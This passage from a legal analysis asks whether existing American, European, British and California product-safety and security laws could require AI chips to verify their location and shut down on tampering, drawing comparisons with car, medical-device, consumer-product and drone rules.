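Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get steel, aircraft and other supplies ahead of civilian customers. It is the only statute in this group that plainly applies to American companies trading with one another, because its powers do not depend on goods crossing a border, a foreign owner or an adversary. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, as it has many times.

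Under its priority power, the government can make a company accept a contract for national defence and fill it before other orders. The Defense Department could use this power to order AI chips with location verification and tamper detection, and the designer couldn't simply refuse, as it could with an ordinary government purchase. But the power covers only the chips in that order, so the company in Texas could still buy a chip without the features.

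The allocation power is more promising because it lets the President distribute materials "upon such conditions" as are necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Officials used it during the Korean War to limit how much copper and aluminium manufacturers could put into civilian goods, which affected the design of many products. A President might similarly allocate AI chips only to buyers that accept location checks.

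The Act lets the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he or she finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips have often been scarce, but the armed forces use a small share of them. The limits on copper in civilian goods saved copper for weapons, whereas a location check doesn't leave the military with any more chips. A judge would therefore probably see the scheme as disguised safety regulation.

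The Act also lets the government collect information about industry. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order, which required companies to report the largest AI models they were training and owners of very large computing clusters to report where those clusters were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order could require the Texan company to report where its chips are, which would serve part of the purpose of location verification. The government would have to trust the answer or send someone to check, and it could not use this power to make the designer put anything in the chip.

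If all these statutes proved too narrow, the President could not order the feature without new legislation. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed it. The Court noted that in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize property in labour disputes and had decided against it. If Congress now enacts a chip-tracking law that applies only to chips abroad, a company that objects to a domestic mandate would be able to argue that Congress likewise chose not to authorise one.

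## What car, medical-device, consumer-product and drone regulation shows

Four federal agencies can require safety features in cars, medical devices, consumer products and aircraft. Each agency's power depends on how Congress defined the product, and a data-centre processor fits none of the definitions. Regulators routinely use these powers over cars and medical devices, and few people object in principle. It may seem natural to regulate AI chips in the same way if they can help someone attack a power grid or design a weapon. One of the four agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires drones to report their location under a rule that closely resembles the sample rule.

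### Cars and the performance standard

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the Department of Transportation, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set safety standards for new vehicles and their parts. Nobody may make, import or sell a new vehicle that does not meet these standards. CaseBriefsCo's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers' Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* quotes the Act's requirement that a standard be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use "objective terms".

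The Act also defines a standard as a minimum level of performance. A performance standard sets what a product must achieve in a test, but not how the maker must build it. For example, NHTSA can require that readings from a dummy in the front seat stay below set limits when the car crashes into a barrier, and the carmaker can choose whether to use an airbag, a different belt or a softer dashboard.

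Carmakers soon challenged the extent of this power. A 1967 rule had put seat belts in new cars, but many people didn't wear them. The department therefore turned to passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, which work without the passenger doing anything. Chrysler and other companies argued that the Act covered only devices that already existed. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the agency could require the industry to develop new technology. But it sent part of the rule back because the rule described the test dummy too loosely to ensure that two laboratories would get the same result from the same car.

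The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of television tuners in 1980, but the tuner statute required only "adequate" reception. A statute as ambitious as the 1966 Act could support the shutdown half of the sample rule before any maker could meet it. Stating that duty in objective terms would be harder. NHTSA can repeat the same crash, but a tampering test has to imitate an attacker who changes methods when one fails. Laboratories grade the tamper resistance of smart cards and similar hardware, but they rely partly on experts' judgment of the time and skill an attack would take. The location duty is easier to test, because an inspector can put a chip in a known place and measure how far off its reported position is.

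NHTSA can regulate any part of a motor vehicle, including the processor that controls the brakes. But the Act defines a motor vehicle as a vehicle made primarily for public roads, so NHTSA cannot regulate the same processor in a data centre.

### The interlock and the airbag

The 1972 version of the rule required passive restraints in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. For the two years before that, carmakers could instead fit an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front fastened their seat belts. Most carmakers chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned standards that required interlocks and gave itself a veto over future rules on passive restraints, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

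No court had found anything wrong with the interlock. Drivers objected to owning a car that could stop them from using it, and they got Congress to act just over a year after the first cars with the interlock went on sale. Data centres have far fewer owners than cars do, but those owners have more money for lobbying and would lose more if their machines stopped.

The Ford administration withdrew the passive restraint rule, the Carter administration revived it, and the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981 before it took effect. NHTSA explained that carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts, most of which owners could permanently detach. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not even considered requiring airbags instead. The Court also held that judges should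 review the withdrawal of a safety standard as they would review its adoption.

The department issued a new version in 1984, which the U.S. Department of Justice later described as requiring passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in beginning in September 1986. Congress required airbags in 1991, which ended the remaining choice of restraint.

*State Farm* makes a mandate more durable because a new administration has to give good reasons for dropping it. A chip mandate under the export laws would lack this protection because the Court applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover most of BIS's work. Chip-security advocates therefore could not have used the case to challenge BIS's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce its AI chip rule.

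### Cars that refuse impaired drivers

In November 2021 Congress ordered a much more ambitious interlock. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the department three years to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. The technology must work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. NHTSA asked the public for information in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) and received more than 3,000 distinct comments. The deadline passed in November 2024 without a rule, though the 2021 law allows up to three more years if a standard could not yet satisfy the 1966 Act. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA still had not proposed a rule in late October 2026.

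NHTSA gave its reasons in a February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. The need is clear, since 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or higher, about 30 per cent of all road deaths. But no car in production can measure that level passively. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warned that a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate could still make millions to tens of millions of mistakes, by stopping sober drivers or letting drunk ones drive. That estimate looks low, because one mistake in every thousand trips would be 227 million a year.

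NHTSA also has to decide what a car should do when it detects alcohol. Before the journey, the car can simply not start moving, but stopping in a traffic lane during the journey could cause a crash. The agency reads "objective terms" to mean that a manufacturer must know for certain, when it certifies a car, whether the car will pass NHTSA's test. NHTSA has therefore built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath in the same way every time.

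Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off its funding (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). In May, Burlison proposed repealing section 24220 (*Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, 2026). The next month the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a transport funding bill that would block work on the rule (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'*, 2026).

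A tamper sensor would raise the same problem of false alarms. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and each chip checks itself once a day with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly detecting an attack. The sensors would disable about 100 good chips on the first day. If the shutdowns were permanent and the errors were independent, about 30 per cent of the chips would be disabled within a year. A maker would need a far lower error rate, or a shutdown that an inspector could reverse.

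In November 2026 NHTSA also proposed delaying its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, a feature that depends heavily on software. The rule requires new cars to brake by themselves for vehicles and pedestrians from September 2029, and the proposal would extend that deadline to September 2031. The agency's administrator explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. Nobody seems to doubt that NHTSA can require a car's computer to perform a particular function, and the argument is about when carmakers can do it well enough.

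### Medical devices and intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a machine is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) power over medical devices therefore depends on intended use, which the agency infers from evidence such as labels, advertisements and the statements of sales staff. An ordinary camera becomes a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting skin cancer.

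The FDA's regulations expressly exempt makers of general-purpose articles, such as laboratory equipment and chemical reagents, from registering with the agency. The exemption applies if people trained to use the articles generally know what they are for and the company does not label or promote them for medical purposes. Processor makers are in much the same position. Software that reads X-rays may be a medical device, but that does not make the server it runs on a medical device. When a chip goes into a scanner, the FDA deals mainly with the company that makes the scanner.

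That company now has to meet a security mandate. For years the FDA had asked manufacturers to protect connected devices against hackers, but mostly through nonbinding guidance. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Act. It covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To get approval, a manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide updates, and list the device's software components, including those it bought from others. It must also design the device with processes that give reasonable assurance of its security. The statute itself imposes these duties, so a manufacturer can't argue that the FDA invented them.

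Section 524B resembles the half of the sample rule that deals with tampering, with two large differences. It protects the patient and the hospital from outsiders, whereas tamper detection in an AI chip would work against the owner. It also applies only to products that already need the FDA's approval, so it didn't extend the agency's authority to any new kind of machine.

The FDA did try to extend its power to a new product, cigarettes, in 1996. Tobacco companies made no medical claims for them, but the agency found that the companies knew nicotine was addictive and designed cigarettes to deliver it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim of authority by five votes to four, and the decision helped to create the major questions doctrine. Justice O'Connor relied partly on later tobacco statutes and partly on a contradiction in the agency's position.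 The Act requires devices to be safe for their intended use, and the FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If cigarettes were devices, the agency would have had to ban them, but Congress had made clear that it wanted them to stay on sale. Congress gave the FDA a separate power over tobacco in 2009.

An agency that uses a statute's power to order features must therefore apply the rest of the statute too. If the FDA treated an AI chip as a medical device, it would have to decide whether the chip was safe and effective for some medical purpose. That question has no sensible answer for a processor used mostly to generate computer code.

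Intended use would also be a poor trigger for a new chip law, because a maker could avoid the law by changing how it describes the chip. The FDA can tolerate this weakness because a company that wants to sell a product to doctors has to say what it is for. AI companies already know what a fast processor can do, and they would buy it even if the maker didn't advertise it for AI.

### Consumer products and the unreasonable-risk test

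The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates thousands of types of product, from cots to lawnmowers. Congress created it in 1972, through the Consumer Product Safety Act, to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury" from consumer products. Its safety standards may set performance requirements or require warnings and instructions, but the Act does not let it prescribe a design as such.

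A Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rule requires the blade of a walk-behind power mower to stop automatically within three seconds after the user lets go of the control on the handle. In *Southland Mower v. CPSC* (1980), the Fifth Circuit upheld this requirement but struck down a separate test of the guard around the grass discharge chute. People were putting their hands and feet near moving blades, a simple danger for which the Commission had solid evidence.

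The Commission fared worse with window blinds. Young children can strangle themselves on the cords, and in 2018 the industry's voluntary standard largely removed cords from ready-made blinds but left them on custom ones. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) extended the restriction to custom products and gave manufacturers 180 days to comply. The manufacturers sued. As Judge Pan (2023) explains in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the Commission had to make several findings before it could issue the rule:

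- the rule, including its starting date, is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury;
- any voluntary industry standard would not reduce the risk enough, or too few companies would follow it;
- the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- no less burdensome requirement would prevent or adequately reduce the risk.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the finding on the voluntary standard because it rested on what Pan called the "common-sense observation" that a blind without a cord can't strangle anyone. But the court struck down the rule on three other grounds. The Commission had counted 209 deaths and near-misses over 13 years but did not publish the underlying incident reports, so nobody could check the count. It had estimated costs mainly from the prices of ready-made blinds, although custom ones can cost as much as $5,000 each. And it had relied on one manufacturer's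 word to insist on the 180-day deadline, against the advice of its staff and the objections of at least 401 commenters.

All three errors would be easy to repeat with AI chips. Much of the evidence on smuggling comes from intelligence reports, which an agency would be reluctant to publish even with names removed. Costs differ greatly between a location check in software and a sealed enclosure with sensors. No maker could meet the shutdown duty in 180 days. The voluntary-standards requirement might also help the industry. If most chip makers adopted a tool like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and it worked well enough, an agency under a statute like this one could not impose its own rule.

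The Commission could not issue the sample rule in any case. The Act excludes articles that companies don't customarily produce or distribute for consumers to buy or use, and few households buy data-centre processors. The Act also defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. An adversary's army gaining computing power is not itself such a risk, so the Commission would have to trace it to an injury caused by the product.

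A gaming graphics card is a consumer product, so the Commission could require a safety feature in one if, for instance, it tended to catch fire. This authority covers chips in people's homes but not the much more powerful ones in data centres, which is roughly the reverse of what supporters of the sample rule want.

### Drones that broadcast where they are

The FAA has wide powers over aircraft. It can make rules on identifying them and preventing collisions, and set minimum standards it finds necessary for "safety in air commerce and national security". Congress nevertheless gave it separate instructions on small drones. At first, a 2012 statute barred the agency from making any rule about model aircraft, which included hobbyists' drones. The FAA required hobbyists to register their drones anyway, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the requirement in 2017.

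By then Congress had begun to change its mind. In 2016 it told the FAA to develop standards for identifying drone owners and operators remotely, and to issue suitable regulations or guidance, and in 2018 it removed most of the exemption for hobbyists. The FAA published its Remote ID rule in January 2021, after receiving about 53,000 comments.

As Judge Pillard (2022) describes in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, the rule covers registered drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams). A new drone must continuously broadcast its serial number, position, altitude and speed, and the position of its control station. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a smartphone. The operator may not turn the broadcast off, and must land as soon as practicable if it fails. Owners of older drones can add a broadcasting module or fly only in designated areas.

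The detailed requirements are even closer to the sample rule. Before take-off, a new drone must test the Remote ID equipment that reports its location, and it must be unable to take off if the equipment isn't working. The rule binds manufacturers as well as users, and manufacturers must design drones so that the Remote ID function is harder to tamper with.

The FAA's drone rule is less demanding than the sample rule in one respect: it requires manufacturers to reduce people's ability to tamper, which they can do with ordinary engineering. It does not require a drone to detect every intrusion and disable itself. A chip rule worded like the FAA's would be much easier to meet in 2026 than the sample rule.

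The case against the rule, also known as *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*, was about privacy and procedure. Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned the drone shop RaceDayQuads, did not dispute that the FAA could require remote identification for legitimate safety reasons, which would have been hard to dispute after the 2016 and 2018 statutes. The D.C. Circuit's decision upholding the rule is therefore good authority on whether the government may require location reporting, but it does not help an agency that lacks an instruction from Congress.

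### The Fourth Amendment objection

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a warrant before it can track someone. Brennan argued that Remote ID amounted to constant tracking without a warrant. He wanted the court to strike down the whole rule, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application. The court rejected his claim mainly because drones fly in the open air, where anyone can see them, so an operator has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a flight.

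Pillard also explained why Remote ID was unlike the long-term tracking of cars and mobile phones that the Supreme Court has ruled against. Installing equipment that could reveal a location is not in itself a search, because a search happens only when the government uses the equipment. The signals reach about a mile, and hobbyists fly for an average of only 94 minutes a month. The FAA had no plans to store the data, and only the agency could match a serial number to an owner's name. The court left open whether a particular use of the system might violate somebody's rights.

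Some of this reasoning does not carry over to AI chips. The FAA exempted drones flying indoors, but a processor runs day and night inside a locked building. The FAA had also dropped an earlier plan for drones to report over the internet to private companies, which would have logged the data for the agency, and the court mentioned that change in the rule's favour. Location verification for chips looks more like the abandoned plan, since the chip replies over the internet to a server that can keep a permanent record.

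But a chip's location reveals much less about a person than a phone's does. The Supreme Court objected to phone tracking because a phone goes wherever its owner goes, including to a doctor or a church, whereas a server may stay in the same rack for years. A timed check also gives only a rough position and doesn't show what happens inside the building. Usage metering would be harder to defend because it would reveal something about private activity that no outsider could see.

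The government might argue that data centres are a "closely regulated" business, which officials can sometimes inspect without a warrant. The FAA made a similar argument about aviation, but the court did not need to rule on it. The argument would be difficult to make for data centres. In a 2015 case about hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries, including liquor and firearms, and refused to add hotels. It also held that hotels must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review police demands for their records. An agency could protect a chip rule by giving data-centre operators the same opportunity.

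The location half of the sample rule would probably survive a challenge like Brennan's. The objection matters mostly for the rule's domestic version, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreigner's property abroad from American searches.

### Whether chips are like other dangerous products

The obvious objection to the comparison is that a general-purpose chip has no single use. NHTSA can design a test because it knows that people will drive cars on roads and that some of them will crash. The same processor might run a weather forecast and help someone write malicious software. The Supreme Court relied on a similar point about lawful uses when it refused to restrict the Betamax, though that case concerned a judge's power under copyright law, not safety regulation.

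Having many uses does not by itself prevent a product from being regulated, however. Cars must meet the same safety standards whatever their drivers use them for. This works because Congress defined the class of vehicle and NHTSA can identify hazards common to every vehicle in it. AI chips also share a hazard, since people can move any of them to places where the law does not allow them. A location check addresses this without identifying which program is running.

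Product safety rules can address harm that users cause. Cars do much of their harm through their drivers, and section 24220 addresses drunk driving through the design of the car. This weakens the argument that chips do no harm themselves because the damage comes from software and the people who use it. But harm from chips is harder to trace. A crash follows the driver's mistake within seconds, and police record the deaths. Between an AI chip and an injury there may be a company that trains a model, another that offers it to the public and a criminal who misuses it. An agency that had to weigh costs against benefits would struggle to estimate how many injuries a location check would prevent.

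The sample rule is mainly meant to keep AI chips away from certain owners and would not make a chip safer in the hands of a lawful buyer who intended to misuse it, so rules against car theft are a closer comparison than airbags. In 1968 the Department of Transportation adopted a standard requiring cars to have key-operated locks that prevent a thief from driving away. It justified the standard under the 1966 Act by arguing that stolen cars were more likely to crash. In 1984 Congress passed a separate statute requiring manufacturers to put identification numbers on car parts, mainly to help the police trace stolen ones, and limited the cost to $15 a car. An agency can thus treat theft as a safety problem if it can show that theft leads to injuries, but requiring parts to be marked mainly to trace stolen property took a different law.

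The form of these rules supports the comparison more clearly. Performance standards address the complaint that officials would end up designing chips. An agency could require that a chip's reported location be accurate to within a set distance, even when an attacker delays its replies or uses a private fibre line, and let each maker choose the method. Makers could then also replace timed checks with better methods. However, a demanding standard may leave only one workable design, and when carmakers had a choice in 1973, most of them chose the interlock.

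### Why the existing mandates were lawful

For the mandates that survived in court, Congress had named a class of product, defining cars and drones by physical type and consumer goods by market. The agency could act against manufacturers, and the required feature addressed a harm that the statute mentioned, such as road deaths, injuries at home or danger in the air. A general statute was enough for passive restraints and mower blades, so Congress does not have to name each feature, though it did have to give the agency power over the product.

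Limits on the agencies also helped. Tests such as "practicable" and "reasonably necessary" gave manufacturers grounds for objecting to particular rules, and judges a way to strike down a bad rule without denying the agency's power. After the decision on window blinds, for instance, the CPSC could still regulate cords if it published its data, corrected its cost estimates and set a realistic deadline. By contrast, if a court struck down the domestic version of the sample rule because the agency lacked authority, the agency could not fix the rule with better evidence.

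These agencies can affect general-purpose processors only through the products that contain them. NHTSA can regulate what a processor does in a car, and the FAA can regulate what one does in a drone. The FDA can require the manufacturer of a medical scanner to secure the computer inside it. A server in a data centre is not a vehicle, an aircraft, a medical device or a consumer product, and Congress has not created a safety regulator for servers.

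## European, British and US state laws that cover computers as products

The European Union has already passed a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, that covers servers and the chips inside them. From 11 December 2027, it will set security requirements for nearly every computer, program and processor that companies sell in the EU. The Act's definition of the products it covers is broad enough to include computers, so its drafters didn't have to fit them into an older law about radios or cars. But the Act protects a machine's owner from outsiders, whereas the sample rule would restrain the owner.

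Britain's law is narrower and exempts most computers, while California has put a duty on operating systems rather than on the computers that run them. US state laws also face constitutional objections, and the free speech objection would apply equally to a federal mandate.

### Europe's first attempt, through radio law

The EU first required cybersecurity in devices through its law on radio equipment, much as the FCC used section 302a to protect routers from reprogramming. The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 lists several requirements that the European Commission, the EU's executive, may apply to any class of radio equipment it chooses. Three of them concern security and require equipment to avoid harming the network or misusing its resources, to protect personal data and privacy, and to guard against fraud. The Commission can therefore regulate radio devices for reasons unrelated to interference,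 a power the FCC is still trying to establish in court.

The European Commission used that power in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022). The regulation applies the network requirement to any radio equipment that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device. The privacy requirement also covers toys, baby monitors and wearable devices that never go online, if they can process personal data. The fraud requirement applies only to internet-connected equipment that lets people transfer money.

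According to one of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the rules in an EU law, the directive does not distinguish between a device's radio and non-radio functions. Every part of a Wi-Fi laptop must therefore comply, including the processor. A server that connects only by cable is not covered, even if it contains the same processor, because it is not radio equipment. This makes little sense for a security rule, since attackers can reach a wired machine over the internet just as easily.

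The Commission delayed the start of the rules from August 2024 to August 2025 to allow time for technical standards, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive EU RED Executive Brief* (2025). Three standards are now available, and manufacturers may choose whether to use them, according to the UK Government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*. The regulation will apply for less than two and a half years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals it from the day the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, because the Act includes all the regulation's requirements.

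### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which means software and hardware, including components sold separately. The product's intended or reasonably foreseeable use must include a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The Act therefore covers an AI chip that reaches the internet only through its server, and the chip's designer must comply if it sells the chip separately. By contrast, the FCC's approval rules usually apply only to the finished server.

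The phrase "reasonably foreseeable use" also lets regulators consider how people are likely to use a chip. A maker therefore can't escape the Act by describing its chip differently, though this kind of avoidance is possible under American medical-device law.

The Act leaves out medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own security rules, and anything developed exclusively for defence or national security. It also applies only to products supplied commercially, so it does not cover AI chips that a cloud company designs and keeps in its own data centres. The sample rule has the same gap. Most cloud services fall under a separate EU law on the security of important networks.

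Manufacturers must assess each product's security risks and meet a list of requirements where relevant. If they consider a requirement inapplicable, they must justify this in writing. They may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must have secure default settings, control access, protect data and be able to receive security updates. Manufacturers must also fix flaws throughout a support period and keep a list of the product's main software components. These are mostly performance requirements, like those for American cars.

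Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products they sold years ago. Its design duties start on 11 December 2027, and a manufacturer that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act sorts products into classes according to how much harm a security failure could do, and the class determines who checks them.

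| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most products, including processors without security functions | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, routers, microprocessors with security-related functions | The manufacturer, if it follows approved standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors | An outside body |
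| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements (small chips that store keys) | An outside body, or a certification scheme if the Commission makes one compulsory |

A product's class depends on its core function, and including a component from a higher class does not by itself put the product in that class. An AI chip with a small secure element for its location key would probably remain an ordinary product. If regulators treated it as a tamper-resistant microprocessor, the maker would need an outside assessment because it had added a security feature. The assessment would test the feature, but the requirement might discourage makers from adding it voluntarily.

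### Whether the Act could require a chip to limit its owner

Several of the Act's requirements protect the user, although they resemble the half of the sample rule that deals with tampering. A product must guard its programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", whereas the sample rule is meant to stop changes that the user has authorised, such as replacing the firmware to fake a location. The Act also requires a product to keep its essential functions available after an incident, while the sample rule would shut the chip down.

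The Act is no better suited to requiring location verification. It allows a product to process only the data it needs for its intended purpose. The product must also let users opt out of having its internal activity recorded, and a smuggler would opt out. The Act also defines a cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a smuggled chip that works as designed has not had an incident.

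A maker could probably still sell a chip with both a shutdown circuit and location reporting in Europe. The maker would have to address the circuit in the product's risk assessment, since an attacker who gained control of it could disable a data centre. The maker might also argue that reporting a location is part of the product's intended purpose. It is hard to predict whether European regulators would accept that argument for a feature that the United States had ordered.

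The Commission cannot add requirements to the Act's basic list on its own, though it can add categories to the important and critical classes and make certification compulsory for critical products. If a product complies with the Act but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk and threatens something like public health or essential services, a national regulator can order the maker to remove the risk or withdraw the product. That power might cover an order to fix a dangerous chip, but not a general duty to track every chip.

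Individual countries have even less freedom over what companies may sell, because the Act prevents them from blocking a compliant product by adding their own cybersecurity requirements. They may still set stricter requirements for products that they buy, or that people use for specific purposes such as defence. Germany could therefore require tamper-evident chips in a military data centre, but could not cite cybersecurity to require that every chip sold in Germany be tamper-evident. Countries may also restrict suppliers because of "non-technical factors", such as a foreign government's influence over them. Such restrictions are closer to the FCC's Covered List than to a design mandate.

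### Article 114 and the single market

Like Congress, the EU has only the powers granted to it, in its case by treaties between its member countries. The Cyber Resilience Act relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods can move freely. According to the Act's recitals, differing national cybersecurity rules would create legal uncertainty and unnecessary costs for companies. A single set of requirements for the whole market fits the purpose of Article 114 well.

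Article 114 lets the EU regulate products only if the rules improve the working of the market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising, because banning advertisements on items such as posters and ashtrays did little to help trade between countries. The Court accepted that the directive could also pursue public health if it met the market condition.

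The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could pass a chip-tracking law under Article 114 if member countries were starting to adopt conflicting rules. If the aim were instead to keep chips out of hostile countries, the EU's power over foreign trade would be a better basis, since it already supports EU export controls on dual-use goods. The treaties also leave national security to the member countries. The EU could probably find a legal basis for either version of the sample rule, but each would require a new law.

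### Britain's exception for computers

The UK's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* lets ministers set security requirements by regulation for products that can connect to the internet or another network, except those they exclude.

The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) set modest initial requirements, which took effect on 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one. The manufacturer must publish a contact for people who find security flaws and say how long it will provide updates. That period can be short, but the manufacturer can't shorten it after publishing it.

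The regulations exclude desktop computers, laptops, and tablets that cannot connect to a mobile network, unless the manufacturer designed them exclusively for children under 14. The Wi-Fi version of a tablet can therefore be exempt even though the mobile version must comply. The regulations do not explain the exclusion, but while developing the policy, the government argued that ordinary computers' operating systems already had security features, that the antivirus market was mature, and that including these computers would burden manufacturers disproportionately.

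That argument concerns whether regulation is worthwhile, not whether ministers have the power to regulate. Parliament's definition is broad enough to include laptops, so ministers could remove the exception with another regulation if both Houses approved. An American agency that lacks authority over a product cannot bring it under its authority by regulation. The British law would still be a poor basis for the sample rule, because it protects consumer products and their users and does not cover chips that companies sell only to data centres.

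Britain also accepts certain security labels from Japan and Singapore as proof of compliance. If several countries required the same feature in AI chips, similar arrangements would spare makers from proving compliance separately in each one.

### California's age signal

Unlike Congress or a federal agency, a US state legislature doesn't need a specific grant of power to regulate products sold within the state, though it must comply with the Constitution and federal law.

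California used this general power in 2025 to pass the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is meant to tell apps which of their users are children. *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to amend the Act, describes the alternatives as unattractive because children can lie when a website asks their age, and checks of identity documents or faces require people to hand over sensitive data to many companies.

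GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) page reproduces the Act as amended in September 2026. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It must then tell any app that requests the user's age range whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. The Act doesn't require proof of age. App developers must request the age range and generally rely on it unless they have clear and convincing evidence that it is wrong. For devices set up before 2027, operating system providers have until July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age.

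Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each affected child if the violation is negligent and $7,500 if it is intentional. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong signal.

California's age verification law covers computers and "other general-purpose computing devices", whereas similar laws in Texas and Utah cover only mobile devices, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom*. The duty still falls on software companies. An early version of the bill applied to any "covered manufacturer", which included device makers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043*. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025) records that the state Senate limited the bill to operating system providers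 and application developers. A company like Apple has to comply because it writes an operating system, but a company that makes only processors does not.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill but asked lawmakers to address complaints from streaming services, which already offer separate profiles for family members, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. The resulting bill, AB 1856, originally would have extended the system to websites, and EFF opposed that change. *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that legislators removed the extension in July, and EFF withdrew its opposition in a letter to a Senate committee, *A.B. 1856* (2026). The Assembly approved the final version 69–0.

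AB 1856 also exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and share it. Volunteers who write free software would have struggled to comply and could not have stopped users from deleting the age question. EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) welcomed the exemption but found it unclear what happens when a company builds such a system into a commercial product. The sample rule would raise the same question if its location check ran in open-source firmware.

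The Act will hardly affect AI data centres. A server is arguably a general-purpose computing device, but the duty applies only if the operating system has an account setup feature, and most such servers run versions of Linux, which is open-source. The amended Act also does not apply to "the delivery or use of a physical product". Read literally, the phrase would exempt every computer, but a court would probably read it more narrowly because it comes from the draft that covered websites, where it was an exception to the definition of an online service.

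### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

Some state legislators have proposed requiring a more intrusive function in 3D printers. As introduced in early 2026, California's AB 2047 would have required printers to detect designs for firearm parts and refuse to print them. The state's Department of Justice would have set the standards and listed approved models, and from 2029 sellers could have offered only those models. The bill would also have punished people who disabled the check. Legislators in New York and Washington State introduced similar proposals that year.

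A 3D printer can make almost any shape, just as a processor can run almost any program, and these bills would have required the printer to act against its owner's wishes. This makes them closer to the sample rule than any other state measure discussed here, but they are more technically ambitious than that rule. A printer usually receives a list of movements rather than a labelled picture of the finished object, so the software would have to work out the shape and compare it with known gun parts. Many such parts look like ordinary tubes or brackets, and an owner could split a design into pieces. A location check doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on what the machine is doing.

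### Computer code as speech

A company that objects to a design mandate may argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On this argument, programmers express themselves in code, so an order to write a particular function is an order to speak. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government found another way into the phone and dropped its demand, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

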